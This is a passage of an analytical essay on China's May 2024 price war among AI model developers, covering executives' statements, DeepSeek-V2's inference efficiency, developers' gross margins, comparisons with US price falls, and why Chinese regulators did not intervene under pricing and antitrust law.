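In this example, a regulator that banned the cuts would make both cloud companies richer at their customers' expense. But the result depends on how customers respond, because a company that cuts alone gains only if it ends up with more than 83 of the 100 customers. The dilemma also disappears if low prices raise the total to 167 customers, since both companies could then cut and earn as much as before. ByteDance's daily token use had grown 33-fold by December 2024. Token use doesn't measure the number of customers, but this growth suggests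 that the real companies may have given up much less than the table implies.

### What the executives said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had not meant to start a price war. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates in full, he said the company had "accidentally" become a catfish, meaning a newcomer that stirs up a sluggish market. DeepSeek had set its prices slightly above cost, and the strength of the reaction surprised him. He said that winning users was not the main purpose, and that costs had fallen because the company was researching new model designs, which it needed for its real goal, artificial general intelligence.

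Liang did not count Zhipu as a real follower, because it had cut the price of only an entry-level model. He considered ByteDance the first, because it lowered the price of its flagship to DeepSeek's level, which led the other large companies to cut their prices too. Liang believed that these companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek, and he had not expected anyone to sell at a loss. In his view, the contest then came to follow the "subsidy-burning logic of the internet era".

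His account of the sequence matches the list prices, except that Doubao Pro had no earlier public price to reduce. His claim about losses is weaker, because he was a competitor without access to ByteDance's accounts. Unnamed sources told Jiemian News that the Doubao models still earned a positive gross margin after the cuts (*ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing*).

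ByteDance and Alibaba explained their prices without mentioning rivals. At the Doubao launch, Tan said a good model should be "affordable to everyone" and that heavy use improves a model and lowers the cost of running it (Dong). He also argued that applications were at an early stage and would spread only if costs came down (Lv). Liu Weiguang, head of Alibaba's public cloud business, told the Wuhan summit that the company had lowered the threshold for businesses to use models (quoted in Le). In September, Alibaba Cloud's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called inference cost critical to the spread of applications and promised further reductions (Chen, *Alibaba’s Cloud Computing Arm to Keep Slashing AI Model Prices, CEO Says*, 2024).

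These reasons plausibly explain why a company might want low prices, but they would have applied just as well in March or July, so they don't explain why so many companies cut prices in the same fortnight. Competition explains the timing better. In 2026 Tan gave a different reason, saying that prices had fallen in 2024 because models "were only worth that much at the time". That is hard to reconcile with his claim at the launch that Doubao Pro matched models costing 120 yuan.

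### The start-ups that refused

Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI rejected the cuts on the day Alibaba and Baidu made them. He told reporters that they resembled the methods of ofo, a bicycle-sharing company that burned through its investors' money and collapsed, and said both sides would lose. He argued that customers with difficult tasks would hardly care whether a million tokens cost a few yuan or somewhat more than ten. 01.AI would never match a price that depended on subsidies, he said, and would sell abroad if Chinese rivals preferred losing everything to letting someone else win. Lee also likened his company to Tesla, which he said does not cut prices just because another brand is cheaper, although Tesla had helped start the price war among carmakers.

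Five months later 01.AI launched a new flagship model, Yi-Lightning, at 0.99 yuan per million tokens, about a twentieth of the price Lee had defended in May. Lee, who had refused to sell at a loss, said the new price still left a small profit, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). He had also said in May that the industry could expect inference costs to fall tenfold every year. Even so, by October 01.AI's pricing was in line with the price war it had declined to join.

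Other start-ups were less outspoken. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in June that his company did not "blindly get involved in price wars" and was focusing on its model's performance, as Global Times reported. Baichuan seems never to have refused to join. Its chief executive, Wang Xiaochuan, welcomed the price war at the same event because it would bring models to more people and persuade companies to stop wasting talent and money on models of their own.

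### The predicted squeeze and what followed

Many observers expected the start-ups to suffer whatever they did. 王 and 王 reasoned that start-ups would run out of cash if they joined the price war and out of customers if they didn't, and that investors would then lose interest too. *A price war erupts among China's AI-model builders* predicted that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent would end up with most of the industry and might push Baichuan, Moonshot and Zhipu out of the domestic market. Liang thought that two or three of the six other leading start-ups might survive and that the rest might change into something else. Winston Ma of New York University, in *Why developing countries should look to China to leapfrog into LLM markets*, saw an advantage for start-ups that built applications on other companies' models, because they would now pay less for those models.

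All six start-ups Liang was asked about were still in business in August 2026, but their businesses had diverged, as Ling (2026) describes in *AI六小虎的分水岭*. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, raising HK$4.35 billion and HK$4.82 billion respectively, according to KrASIA. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open model, and promised performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5 at a fraction of the cost, as Fortune (2026) reported. StepFun specialised in models that handle images and sound as well as text. Baichuan moved most of its resources into medicine, and 01.AI turned to AI agents for businesses. Lee had insisted in October 2024 that 01.AI would never give up pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model. In 2025 the company launched a business platform built around DeepSeek's models, and Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance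 would remain as leading Chinese developers, according to an account of the interview on NetEase.

Liang's forecast has held up better than the others. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are still leading developers of general models, and the large companies have not taken over the market. Zhang reports Epoch AI's estimates of annualised revenue for September 2026, which are about 4 billion US dollars for ByteDance, 2.4 billion for Alibaba, 1.8 billion for Zhipu, 1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and 0.8 billion for MiniMax. DeepSeek and the three start-ups earn about two fifths of the six companies' combined revenue, although the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access and leave out other AI income.

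The price war still shaped how the survivors made their money. China Innovation Watch (2026) argues that the collapse of API prices forced Zhipu and MiniMax to change their business models before they listed. Zhipu came to rely on installing models on customers' own machines, a service whose price developers had not cut in May 2024, and MiniMax relied on consumer apps. The pressure on Zhipu was temporary, and it has since gone back to selling access over the internet. According to Zhang, installations brought in 73.7 percent of its revenue in 2025 but only 13.5 percent in the first half of 2026.

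### From price rivalry to racing

The claim that companies that fight on price will also race on capability, or cut corners on safety, is an argument by analogy. If "hold" and "cut" in the table are replaced with "test fully" and "release early", the same logic can lead both companies to release early although both would rather test. No one visibly restrained the rivalry on price, so there is some reason to doubt that anyone would restrain a rivalry of this kind.

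But a company can match a price in four hours, whereas matching a better model takes months. Customers see a price at once but rarely learn how thoroughly a developer tested its model, so skipping tests attracts them only if it brings a useful product to market sooner. A developer can also lose customers or its permission to operate if its model is faulty. The CAC reviews a new model before its public launch, while nobody had to approve a price. The table's numbers were plausible for prices because cloud profits made up for lost model revenue, but no comparable income makes up for a failed release.

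Price rivalry can even direct research toward less risky work, although the resulting efficiency gains can also help developers build more dangerous models. A developer that wants to charge less needs cheaper inference, which it can get from smaller models or more efficient designs, and KrASIA reported new interest in small, economical models in May 2024. A company that assigns engineers to make an existing model cheaper to run has fewer left to work on a more dangerous one. But DeepSeek's savings came from research aimed at general intelligence, and Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek's high margins partly to the company's use of more than 70 percent of its computing power for training instead of serving customers. Cheap inference had not replaced the pursuit of capability by June 2026. Zhipu and DeepSeek were then building models with more than a trillion parameters while Chinese developers still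 competed hard on price, as Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*.

王 and 王 warned that lost revenue would also hurt hiring and investment in data centres and, over time, the development of new models. US chip controls made this worse, since Chinese companies already had trouble getting the computing power they needed. 01.AI's retreat fits the warning, though training costs had been rising anyway and the price war may have been only one cause. Other developers depended less on customers' payments than 王 and 王 assumed. According to Ling, Zhipu spent 4.4 times its revenue on research in 2025, and MiniMax spent 3.2 times. Investors paid for that research. The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, while ByteDance and Tencent drew on profits from their older businesses.

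Wang of Baichuan suggested another way in which low prices could weaken a race. In Cheng Yu's *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (2024), he said that many Chinese companies had trained models out of fear of falling behind, and that with cheap access they would realize they were really users of models rather than developers. Fewer companies would then be racing. Any drop in their number did not last. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, reports that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry have joined the race, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building models from scratch.

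What companies have said and done about development is better evidence of racing. When reporters asked MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, in 2026 when his company would make a profit, he said the industry's core issue was still how to accelerate development. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) places the remark at a briefing by the State Council Information Office, the central government's press office, so Yan evidently did not expect officials to mind. Tan said that summer that the quality of models would decide the contest more than their price, and that ByteDance would update one series of models every one or two weeks. Rivalry over capability was therefore intense while some companies were raising their prices.

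Tan insisted that the frequent updates would go through rigorous evaluation, but outsiders cannot check this. He also said that ByteDance had delayed opening the API for its video model Seedance 2.0 while it worked on copyright protection. The model became popular before the Lunar New Year in 2026, but the API did not open until April, at least two months later. Copyright holders can sue, which gave ByteDance a commercial reason to wait. It might not have such a reason to wait for other tests, such as whether a model is useful in cyberattacks. Still, ByteDance, which had helped start the 2024 price war, delayed one of its most successful products to add safeguards.

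## The view that falling costs explain the cuts

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company could sell its model cheaply because the model was cheap to run. If the other developers' models were also cheap to run, the price cuts of May 2024 mostly passed savings on to customers. In that case, regulators had little to restrain, and we can infer little from their inaction about whether they would hold companies back. 王 and 王, whose think tank belongs to the industry ministry, put falling costs first among the causes of the price war, ahead of the contest for data and users.

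Much of the evidence cited for this view concerns prices, which can also fall because a seller accepts a thinner profit or a loss. *中国大语言模型启动价格战* (2024), a report by the research firm Gartner, puts the fall in the inference cost of Chinese model APIs at more than 90 percent, but this figure appears to refer to what customers paid. Testing the view requires knowing what the developers spent on each token.

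### How DeepSeek-V2 became cheap to run

DeepSeek-V2 needed less computation and memory per token than the company's previous large model, DeepSeek 67B. The paper DeepSeek published with the model in May 2024 explains both reductions.

DeepSeek 67B was a conventional "dense" model, meaning it used all of its 67 billion parameters to process every token. Its successor, DeepSeek-V2, is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all of its layers contain 160 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism picks six of them for each token. Two more experts in each of these layers process every token. Only 21 billion of the model's 236 billion parameters, about 9 percent, are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V2 was therefore more than three times as large as DeepSeek 67B but needed roughly a third of the arithmetic per token.

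The inactive parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may use them, so the model occupies eight graphics processors. Such a machine is economical only if it serves many customers at once, and the number it can serve depends on how much memory the parameters leave free.

The free memory holds the key-value cache. To generate each new token of a reply, the model refers back to all the earlier text. To avoid reprocessing that text every time, the system stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in each layer. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. With long documents, it can fill the machine's memory while the processors still have spare capacity.

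DeepSeek's engineers used a method they called multi-head latent attention, which replaces the full keys and values with one short list of numbers per token and layer, from which the model can recover what it needs. DeepSeek 67B stored 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 95 layers, or 194,560 in all. DeepSeek-V2 stores 576 in each of 60 layers, or 34,560, which is 82 percent fewer. The engineers also compressed each number from the usual 16 bits to about 6. Together these steps shrink the cache by 93.3 percent, the figure in the paper, so the same memory can hold the caches of about 15 times as many conversations.

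DeepSeek measured the new model generating text at up to 5.76 times the maximum rate of DeepSeek 67B. At that rate, an output token costs about 83 percent less on the same hardware. Training also cost 42.5 percent less, but that saving does not affect the cost of answering a customer's request.

The paper's figures also allow a rough check on the launch prices. A machine with eight Nvidia H800 processors generated more than 50,000 output tokens per second, or 180 million an hour, and could process input about twice as fast. DeepSeek later assumed a rent of 2 dollars an hour per processor, or 16 dollars for the machine. At full speed, a million output tokens would then cost about 9 US cents, or 0.6 yuan, and a million input tokens about half as much. DeepSeek charged 2 yuan for output and 1 yuan for input, so it would have covered the rent if the machine was busy about a third of the time.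 Rents may have been higher in 2024, and DeepSeek also had to pay for networking and staff, but its prices left some room for these costs. Liang's statement that he had set the price slightly above cost is therefore believable.

### Cuts to models already on sale

The companies that followed DeepSeek mostly cut the prices of existing models. They could not give a finished model DeepSeek's design without retraining much of it, but they could save money in other ways, such as storing parameters less precisely or keeping their processors busier. China AI Dispatch's *the trade down*, which cites estimates by the bank UBS, reports that leading Chinese developers now use more than 70 percent of their processors' capacity, compared with an industry norm near 40 percent. Going from 40 to 70 percent lowers the cost of a token by about 43 percent, but many of the price cuts in May 2024 were much larger.

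Alibaba's price cut for Qwen-Long is the hardest to explain by falling costs. Alibaba reduced the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens from 40 yuan to 2.5. With unchanged costs, it could break even at the new price only if its old gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying for the service itself) had been at least 94 percent. If the old margin was 83 percent, about what DeepSeek reportedly earned in 2026, the service would have cost Alibaba about 6.8 yuan, and the company would have needed to reduce that by more than 60 percent to break even. Customers use Qwen-Long to read long documents, so they pay mainly for input, whose price fell even further.

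Alibaba may have built up savings over several months and passed them on all at once. Even then, costs would explain how low the price could go but not when Alibaba cut it. Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo, released that September, fits the cost explanation better, because its inference cost and price were both half those of its predecessor.

The best evidence for the cost view comes from 01.AI, which had refused to join the price war. Five months later it priced a new flagship at 0.99 yuan, and Kai-Fu Lee said it still made a small profit at that price. If he was right, a start-up without a cloud business to subsidise it could profitably charge about as much as DeepSeek had charged in May. Competition may therefore have lowered prices some months before better models would have made the cuts possible anyway. But Lee never published the costs behind his claim, and he had a reason to deny that he had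 given in.

### DeepSeek's margins in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek has published more about its costs than any other Chinese developer. On 1 March 2025 it released figures for 24 hours of running V3 and R1, two successors to DeepSeek-V2. The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* calls this the company's first disclosure of its inference margins. The service used an average of about 227 machines with eight H800 processors each, which cost 87,072 dollars for the day at 2 dollars per processor per hour. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* puts the day's theoretical revenue at 562,027 dollars.

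The difference is 474,955 dollars, or 545 percent of the cost, the percentage that made the headlines. As a share of revenue, which is how the other gross margins in this section are calculated, it is 84.5 percent. DeepSeek had improved its software a good deal since V2. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the company spread each model's experts over many machines so that each processor could handle larger batches of requests.

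The revenue was theoretical because DeepSeek never collected it. The company multiplied all the tokens its models had processed that day, 608 billion of input and 168 billion of output, by R1's prices. Many of those tokens came from users of the free website and app. V3 customers paid about half of R1's prices, and there were discounts at night. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower. The cost figure included only an assumed rent for the chips and left out research, training and salaries. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) praises the company's openness but stresses that the profits were only potential.

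If customers had paid V3's regular prices for every token on the day covered by the disclosure, revenue would have been about 280,000 dollars, more than three times the cost. DeepSeek's regular prices were therefore well above the cost of processing the tokens. But some use was free, and at V3's prices customers would have had to pay for about 31 percent of all use for the service to cover its costs. DeepSeek did not publish the actual share.

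A later account gives a similar margin. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an article adapted from the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reports that Liang explained his pricing to investors in May 2026. He wanted the API business to earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months, and he saw no need to raise prices to maximize profit. His calculation spread that cost over about five years.

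Suppose DeepSeek buys equipment for 60 million yuan. Spread over 60 months, it costs 1 million yuan a month. To earn back the price in ten months, the company has to take in 6 million yuan a month. If there are no other costs, 5 million of that is gross profit, a margin of 83.3 percent. The Information, a US technology publication that Zhou cites, reported an actual gross margin of 82.9 percent for DeepSeek's API business from January to July 2026. Zhang gives a slightly lower estimate by Epoch AI of 70 to 80 percent for the V4 models.

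The result depends on how long the equipment stays useful. If the chips in the example lasted only three years, they would cost 1.67 million yuan a month and the margin would fall to 72 percent. Electricity and maintenance would reduce it further. The costs DeepSeek uses to set its prices exclude research, sales and salaries, so a high gross margin does not mean the company is profitable overall.

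DeepSeek's margins in 2026 suggest that very low prices need not be below cost. They do not prove what DeepSeek earned in May 2024, when it had an older model and far fewer customers, and they prove even less about its rivals. In June 2026 an industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). This claim is hard to reconcile with a margin above 80 percent. It may be closer to the truth for input that the system has recently processed and stored, because such input needs very little new computation. DeepSeek charged 0.025 yuan per million tokens for this input.

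### The margins of the other companies

The evidence for ByteDance is weaker. Unnamed sources told Jiemian News that the Doubao models had a positive gross margin, but they gave no figure and made the statement when a newer model launched in January 2025. Doubao Pro was priced almost the same as DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, so ByteDance could have covered its costs if its model was nearly as efficient, but Liang doubted that it was.

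ByteDance's margins also depend on its accounting. Gao and Chen (2026), in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, report a gross margin of 70 percent for its video model Seedance. They point out that ByteDance mainly uses its own data centres and chips, so the margin depends on how many years it spreads the cost of the chips over. Nobody has settled whether AI chips should be depreciated like ordinary servers or faster because they become obsolete sooner, so two companies with identical machines and prices could report different margins.

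Alibaba and Baidu combine model access with other cloud services in their published accounts, so the accounts do not show whether their May 2024 prices covered the cost of inference. The size of the Qwen-Long price cut makes it more likely than not that Alibaba lost money on that model at first.

The start-ups that later listed in Hong Kong had to publish more. Zhang reports that Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of 18.9 percent in 2025 and 24.6 percent in the first half of 2026, by which time the company had raised some prices. MiniMax's gross margin in the first nine months of 2025 was 69.4 percent on its developer platform and business services, but only 4.7 percent on its consumer apps, where about 6 percent of users paid.

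Gross margins of Chinese developers:

| Company and service | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | one day in early 2025 | 84.5% if customers had paid R1's prices for every token |
| DeepSeek, API | January to July 2026 | 82.9% |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | by January 2025 | positive, no figure |
| ByteDance, Seedance video model | first half of 2026 | 70% |
| Zhipu, API | 2025 | 18.9% |
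| Zhipu, API | first half of 2026 | 24.6% |
| MiniMax, platform and business services | January to September 2025 | 69.4% |
| MiniMax, consumer apps | January to September 2025 | 4.7% |

All these figures are later than the price war, and most concern models that did not exist in May 2024. They suggest that DeepSeek could make a comfortable profit at a price that left Zhipu with very little. A price set by the most efficient company could therefore push others to sell below their own costs, even if no company intended to sell at a loss.

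The start-ups' finances look worse when research is counted as a cost. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports that MiniMax had an overall gross margin of 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026 and spent 2.5 times its revenue on research. With research included, nearly any price MiniMax could have charged was below cost. People who say that Chinese developers sell at a loss often include research, while the developers respond with figures that exclude it. What counts as cost under Chinese pricing law is a separate question, and a price below cost is unlawful only if further conditions are met.

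### The free models

Falling costs cannot bring a price to zero. When Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek gave away models in May 2024, they lost money on every token, no matter how efficient they were. But the models were small and cheap to run, so the loss could have been minor.

As a rough calculation, suppose Baidu's two free models together processed 100 billion tokens a day, nearly as many as all of ByteDance's models did in mid-May, at a cost of 1 yuan per million. Baidu would have lost 100,000 yuan a day, or about 9 million yuan a quarter. That is less than 3 percent of the roughly 320 million yuan its cloud business took in from generative AI in the first quarter of 2024, and Baidu could treat the loss as advertising for its paid services. Cheaper inference therefore helps to explain why Baidu could afford to give models away, but its reason for doing so was commercial.

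A free service becomes expensive when enough people use it for demanding tasks. Gao and Chen estimate that ByteDance's free Doubao app, which more than 200 million people used every day, cost tens of millions of yuan a day to run by May 2026. The app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on online shopping. Ordinary text chat cost a few hundredths of a yuan per user per day. At 0.03 yuan each, 200 million users would cost 6 million yuan a day. Image recognition, voice and video chats and longer reasoning cost several to dozens of times as much as text. Seedance earned more than 1 billion yuan a month from business customers, which roughly covered the app's computing costs.

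The Doubao app is a consumer product, and the 2024 price war was over sales to developers, but the app shows that a company can sustain a large subsidy for years if another part of the business pays for it. Doubao's low API prices may have covered their costs while its free app did not, and an investigation into below-cost pricing would have to assess the two separately.

### Price falls outside China

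AI prices also fell steeply in the United States. OpenAI cut its prices per token by nearly 90 percent between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, while its models improved and gained the ability to process images. That is roughly a fourfold reduction per year. In August 2024 Google lowered the input price of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of its smaller models, by 78 percent in a single cut, so very large price cuts to existing models also happened outside China.

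By October 2024 Google was selling an even smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, for 7 US cents per million tokens. IP Carrier (2025), a blog that quotes Stanford University's AI Index, reports that similar performance cost more than 280 times as much in 2022. Seven cents is about 0.5 yuan, which is what Alibaba had charged for Qwen-Long's input five months earlier. The two models are not equivalent, but their similar prices suggest that Alibaba's was not absurdly low by the standards of late 2024.

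Chinese prices may also have been overdue for a cut. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then its best model, on 13 May 2024 at 5 dollars per million input tokens. That week, ERNIE 4.0 and qwen-max cost 120 yuan, or about 17 dollars, for the same amount. Chinese customers were paying more than three times as much for models that few people considered better. List prices in China had barely moved for months while the cost of a given level of performance was falling, so a sudden cut would not have been surprising.

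The research group Epoch AI has measured how quickly that cost falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over three years. They found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

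At a rate of 13-fold a year, prices fall by about 9 percent in two weeks. They would take about 17 months to fall by 97.5 percent, the amount by which Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Even at that rate, a 97.5 percent fall would take ten months. Falling costs can explain the cut only if Alibaba had held back a long series of earlier reductions or had been earning a very large margin.

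Such estimates measure prices, which reflect competition as well as technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To get closer to technical progress alone, it looks at open models, which many companies can host in competition with each other, and removes the effect of falling hardware prices. This leaves a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms. On this estimate, technology accounts for a large part of the fall in prices, but not all of it. Hardware contributes less than algorithms, since the AI Index puts the annual decline in its cost at 30 percent.

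Most of these falls came from new models that replaced more expensive ones. Zhu (2026), in a study also called *The Price of Intelligence*, collected more than 21,000 posted prices and found that the price of a given model fell by only about 10 percent a year in 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52 percent a year. That decline is much slower than Epoch AI's estimate, partly because Zhu follows prices across the market while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each level. If Zhu's figure for unchanged models is typical, the cuts of May 2024 were unusual. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent cut the prices of models already on sale by half or more in a single day, which looks more like a response to rivals than the normal effect of technical progress.

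Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens to reason before they answer. The most capable models can also be expensive per token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 activates about 104 billion parameters for each token, five times as many as DeepSeek-V2. Using a hardware distributor's test, Zhou calculates that renting the chips to process a million input tokens and a million output tokens with K3 would cost about $17.70, although Moonshot's own costs will differ. AI is getting cheaper for a fixed level of performance, but that does not mean developers' total costs are falling.

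Lower costs lead to lower prices only if a company chooses to pass the savings on. China AI Dispatch's *the giveaway* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's engineers cut inference costs by more than half in 2026. OpenAI kept the method secret, and its gross margin rose from 33 to 39 percent in a quarter. DeepSeek published a comparable method. How much of a saving reaches customers depends on competition, so falling costs and rivalry can both help explain the price cuts.

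OpenAI and Google also cut the prices of their models steeply, and no American regulator set or approved those prices. AI prices can therefore fall steeply without anything special about Chinese regulation, whether deliberate encouragement or a failure of control. The American cuts do not prove that Chinese developers covered their costs, because American developers may not have covered theirs. MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East* reports that Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, said the two companies' gross margins had gone from "meaningfully negative" to very positive within 18 months. Prices could have fallen in both countries because investors and profitable parent companies paid for the losses.

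The comparison is some evidence against the idea that Chinese officials quietly held price competition back. If they had, prices should have fallen less in China than in the United States, but the prices of several Chinese models fell at least as much in two weeks as OpenAI's had in 20 months. Part of the difference came from China's high starting prices. Officials may also have seen no harm in cheaper models, so the comparison cannot show what they would have done about a price war they considered destructive.

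## Why regulators let the price war run

Chinese regulators could have opened a legal case over the price cuts of May 2024, but they would have struggled to prove it. They could also have summoned the companies and warned them to stop, which requires no proof of an offence. There is no public record of either step. The reason for this apparent inaction matters because some possible reasons would also keep officials from slowing a risky model release, while others apply only to prices.

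### Two bans on selling below cost

Chinese companies set most of their own prices. Under Article 3 of the Price Law, in force since May 1998, the government sets or guides the prices of a very small number of goods and services and leaves the rest to sellers and the market. In the Chinese government's English text, Article 2 covers services as well as goods, so the law applies to what a developer charges for access to a model.

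Article 14 bans dumping below cost, and the State Council's penalty rules for pricing offences (*价格违法行为行政处罚规定*), last amended in 2010, restate the ban. Under these rules, a seller commits an offence if it dumps goods to squeeze out competitors or monopolise the market, and this disrupts normal business and harms the national interest or the lawful rights of other companies. The ban applies to companies of any size, but they may still clear fresh, seasonal or overstocked goods at a loss.

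Article 22 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, also forbids a dominant company to sell below cost without a justifiable reason. The law presumes that a company is dominant if it has half of the relevant market, meaning the range of products that customers treat as substitutes. It can also presume joint dominance when two companies together have two thirds of the market or three have three quarters.

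| What officials have to show | Price Law, Article 14 | Anti-Monopoly Law, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Price below cost | yes | yes |
| Aim of driving out rivals or monopolising the market | yes | not a separate condition |
| Dominant position | no | yes |
| Harm | disrupted business, and harm to the national interest or to other companies | restricted competition |

The two laws carry very different penalties. Under the Price Law, officials can confiscate illegal gains and impose a fine of up to five times their value. A company that sells at a loss may have no such gains, in which case the fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. If Baidu's free models lost 100,000 yuan a day, as in the rough calculation above, the maximum fine of 1 million yuan would have equalled ten days of losses. In serious cases officials can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, but they were very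 unlikely to do that to Baidu over two small models. The Anti-Monopoly Law allows fines of 1 to 10 percent of the previous year's sales, which would be significant even for a large internet company.

### The law applied to May 2024

Article 14 does not define cost. In cases under the Anti-Monopoly Law, SAMR's 2023 rules on abuse of dominance direct officials mainly to average variable cost, which includes only costs that rise with each additional unit sold and so excludes research and training. A company that already owned its processors could argue that little more than electricity counted. DeepSeek's price was almost certainly lawful by this measure, and Qwen-Long's might have been too, although it probably did not cover Alibaba's full cost of inference at first. The free models could not have passed on their own, but Baidu could have asked officials to judge them together with the paid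 cloud services they promoted.

Intent would have been harder to prove, because every company that cuts a price hopes to win customers from others. Chinese courts have had to distinguish that aim from an attempt to drive rivals out. He Wei and Wu Fangshuo (2024) review such cases for the law firm Han Kun in *购物节大促期间低于成本促销不构成不正当竞争*. In one case, an online shop complained that a competitor had sold 13 speaker models below cost before the Singles' Day shopping festival of 2021. Two Beijing courts dismissed the claim because the discounts lasted about a week, followed the custom of the festival and could not have pushed anyone out of the market. In another case, a supplier of magnetic separators, machines that sort minerals, had let a customer try one for free. A Shanghai court cleared the supplier, which was a latecomer without a market advantage, and added that selling a newly developed product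 below cost to promote it is not predatory pricing.

ByteDance could have used the Shanghai reasoning, since Doubao was a newcomer to the market. Alibaba's position was weaker because Qwen-Long was already on sale and its price cut had no end date. iFlytek's was weaker still, since no judge could compare a permanently free model to a week of festival discounts. But the court cases were private suits under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and they do not settle how SAMR would have read the Price Law. The unfair-competition law had its own ban on dumping from 1993 until 2017. He and Wu explain that legislators removed it because they had come to see dumping as a way for a dominant company to destroy weaker rivals. That view would have favoured the developers in May 2024.

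No developer was clearly dominant. Customers could choose among hundreds of models, and the four internet groups were undercutting each other. Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025), in *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, point out that officials would first have trouble defining the market. The technology changes quickly, general models compete with specialised ones, and a company can gain power by controlling chips, data, models and applications together without leading in any one of them. A regulator that defined the market as cloud computing, which is more concentrated, would have had to show that giving away models restricted competition in cloud services even as state-owned telecom companies were expanding there.

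In May 2024, the harm from the price war was still only predicted. No leading start-up had closed, and customers were paying less. *平台掠夺性定价的动机与福利效应* (Yu Zuo and Zhang Erpeng, 2024) models predatory pricing in two stages, in which a platform first drives out its rival with low prices and then raises them to recover its losses. The less efficient the predator is compared with its rival, the greater the loss to society. If Liang Wenfeng was right that the big companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek, driving it out would have been the more damaging kind of predation. But the platform can recover its losses only if its rivals disappear, and DeepSeek itself had set the low price. A company accused of harming the national interest could also have cited in its defence the government's own AI+ programme, announced two months earlier.

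A Price Law case against the free models therefore had the best chance, but it still required proof of intent. Liu Kai's 2023 paper *价格行为规制的法理逻辑* argued that Article 14 needed clearer limits on what counts as dumping. Liu put freedom of pricing first and held that the state should intervene only in an emergency, under monopoly or where buyers lack information, and then only if the public interest suffers. Officials who shared this view would have seen little reason to intervene in a contest among many sellers that posted their prices online.

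### What regulators could do without a case

SAMR could have sent Alibaba or ByteDance a letter of reminder within days, without winning a case. In 2024 it was extending a system of graded notices that ran from such a letter through a summons to a formal investigation. The annual report of SAMR's anti-monopoly bureau (国家反垄断局), *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2024)*, records that officials gave reminder letters to the Chinese units of five foreign car brands that January, pointing out conduct that risked breaking the law.

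A general order to stop cutting prices would have conflicted with the government's instructions to officials to interfere less. On 11 May 2024, between the releases of DeepSeek-V2 and Doubao, the State Council approved the Regulations on Fair Competition Review, which took effect on 1 August. They require government bodies to check their own policies for harm to competition, and Article 11 forbids policies that unlawfully interfere with the level of market-set prices. There are exceptions, for example for national security and technological progress, but officials would have needed a legal basis to set a price floor for tokens. The regulations did not prevent officials from warning a single company.

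### SAMR's record in 2024

SAMR is not known to have published any decision, warning or statement about model prices in 2024. The bureau's report covers five cases of abuse of dominance that year, with 106.9 million yuan in fines and confiscated gains. Four concerned water or gas suppliers and the fifth a seller of financial data. The companies had forced customers to deal with a chosen supplier, imposed unreasonable conditions or refused to sell, but none was penalised for selling below cost.

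The report includes a study of cloud services, the business through which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent sold their models. The study describes the market as highly concentrated and fiercely competitive. It warns that providers might refuse to serve competitors, force customers to buy extra services, or treat similar customers differently, but it does not list low prices among the risks. A study of electric-vehicle charging in the same report does recommend monitoring areas where companies sell below cost. The bureau's staff therefore saw below-cost sales as a possible problem, but did not raise it for cloud services.

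SAMR was also in regular contact with Alibaba while supervising the last part of the three-year correction programme that followed the company's record fine. Alibaba completed the programme in 2024. If officials disliked the Qwen-Long price, they could easily have raised it with the company, and they may have done so privately. The report also says that officials summoned unnamed platform companies in fields with many complaints, but it does not describe what the talks covered.

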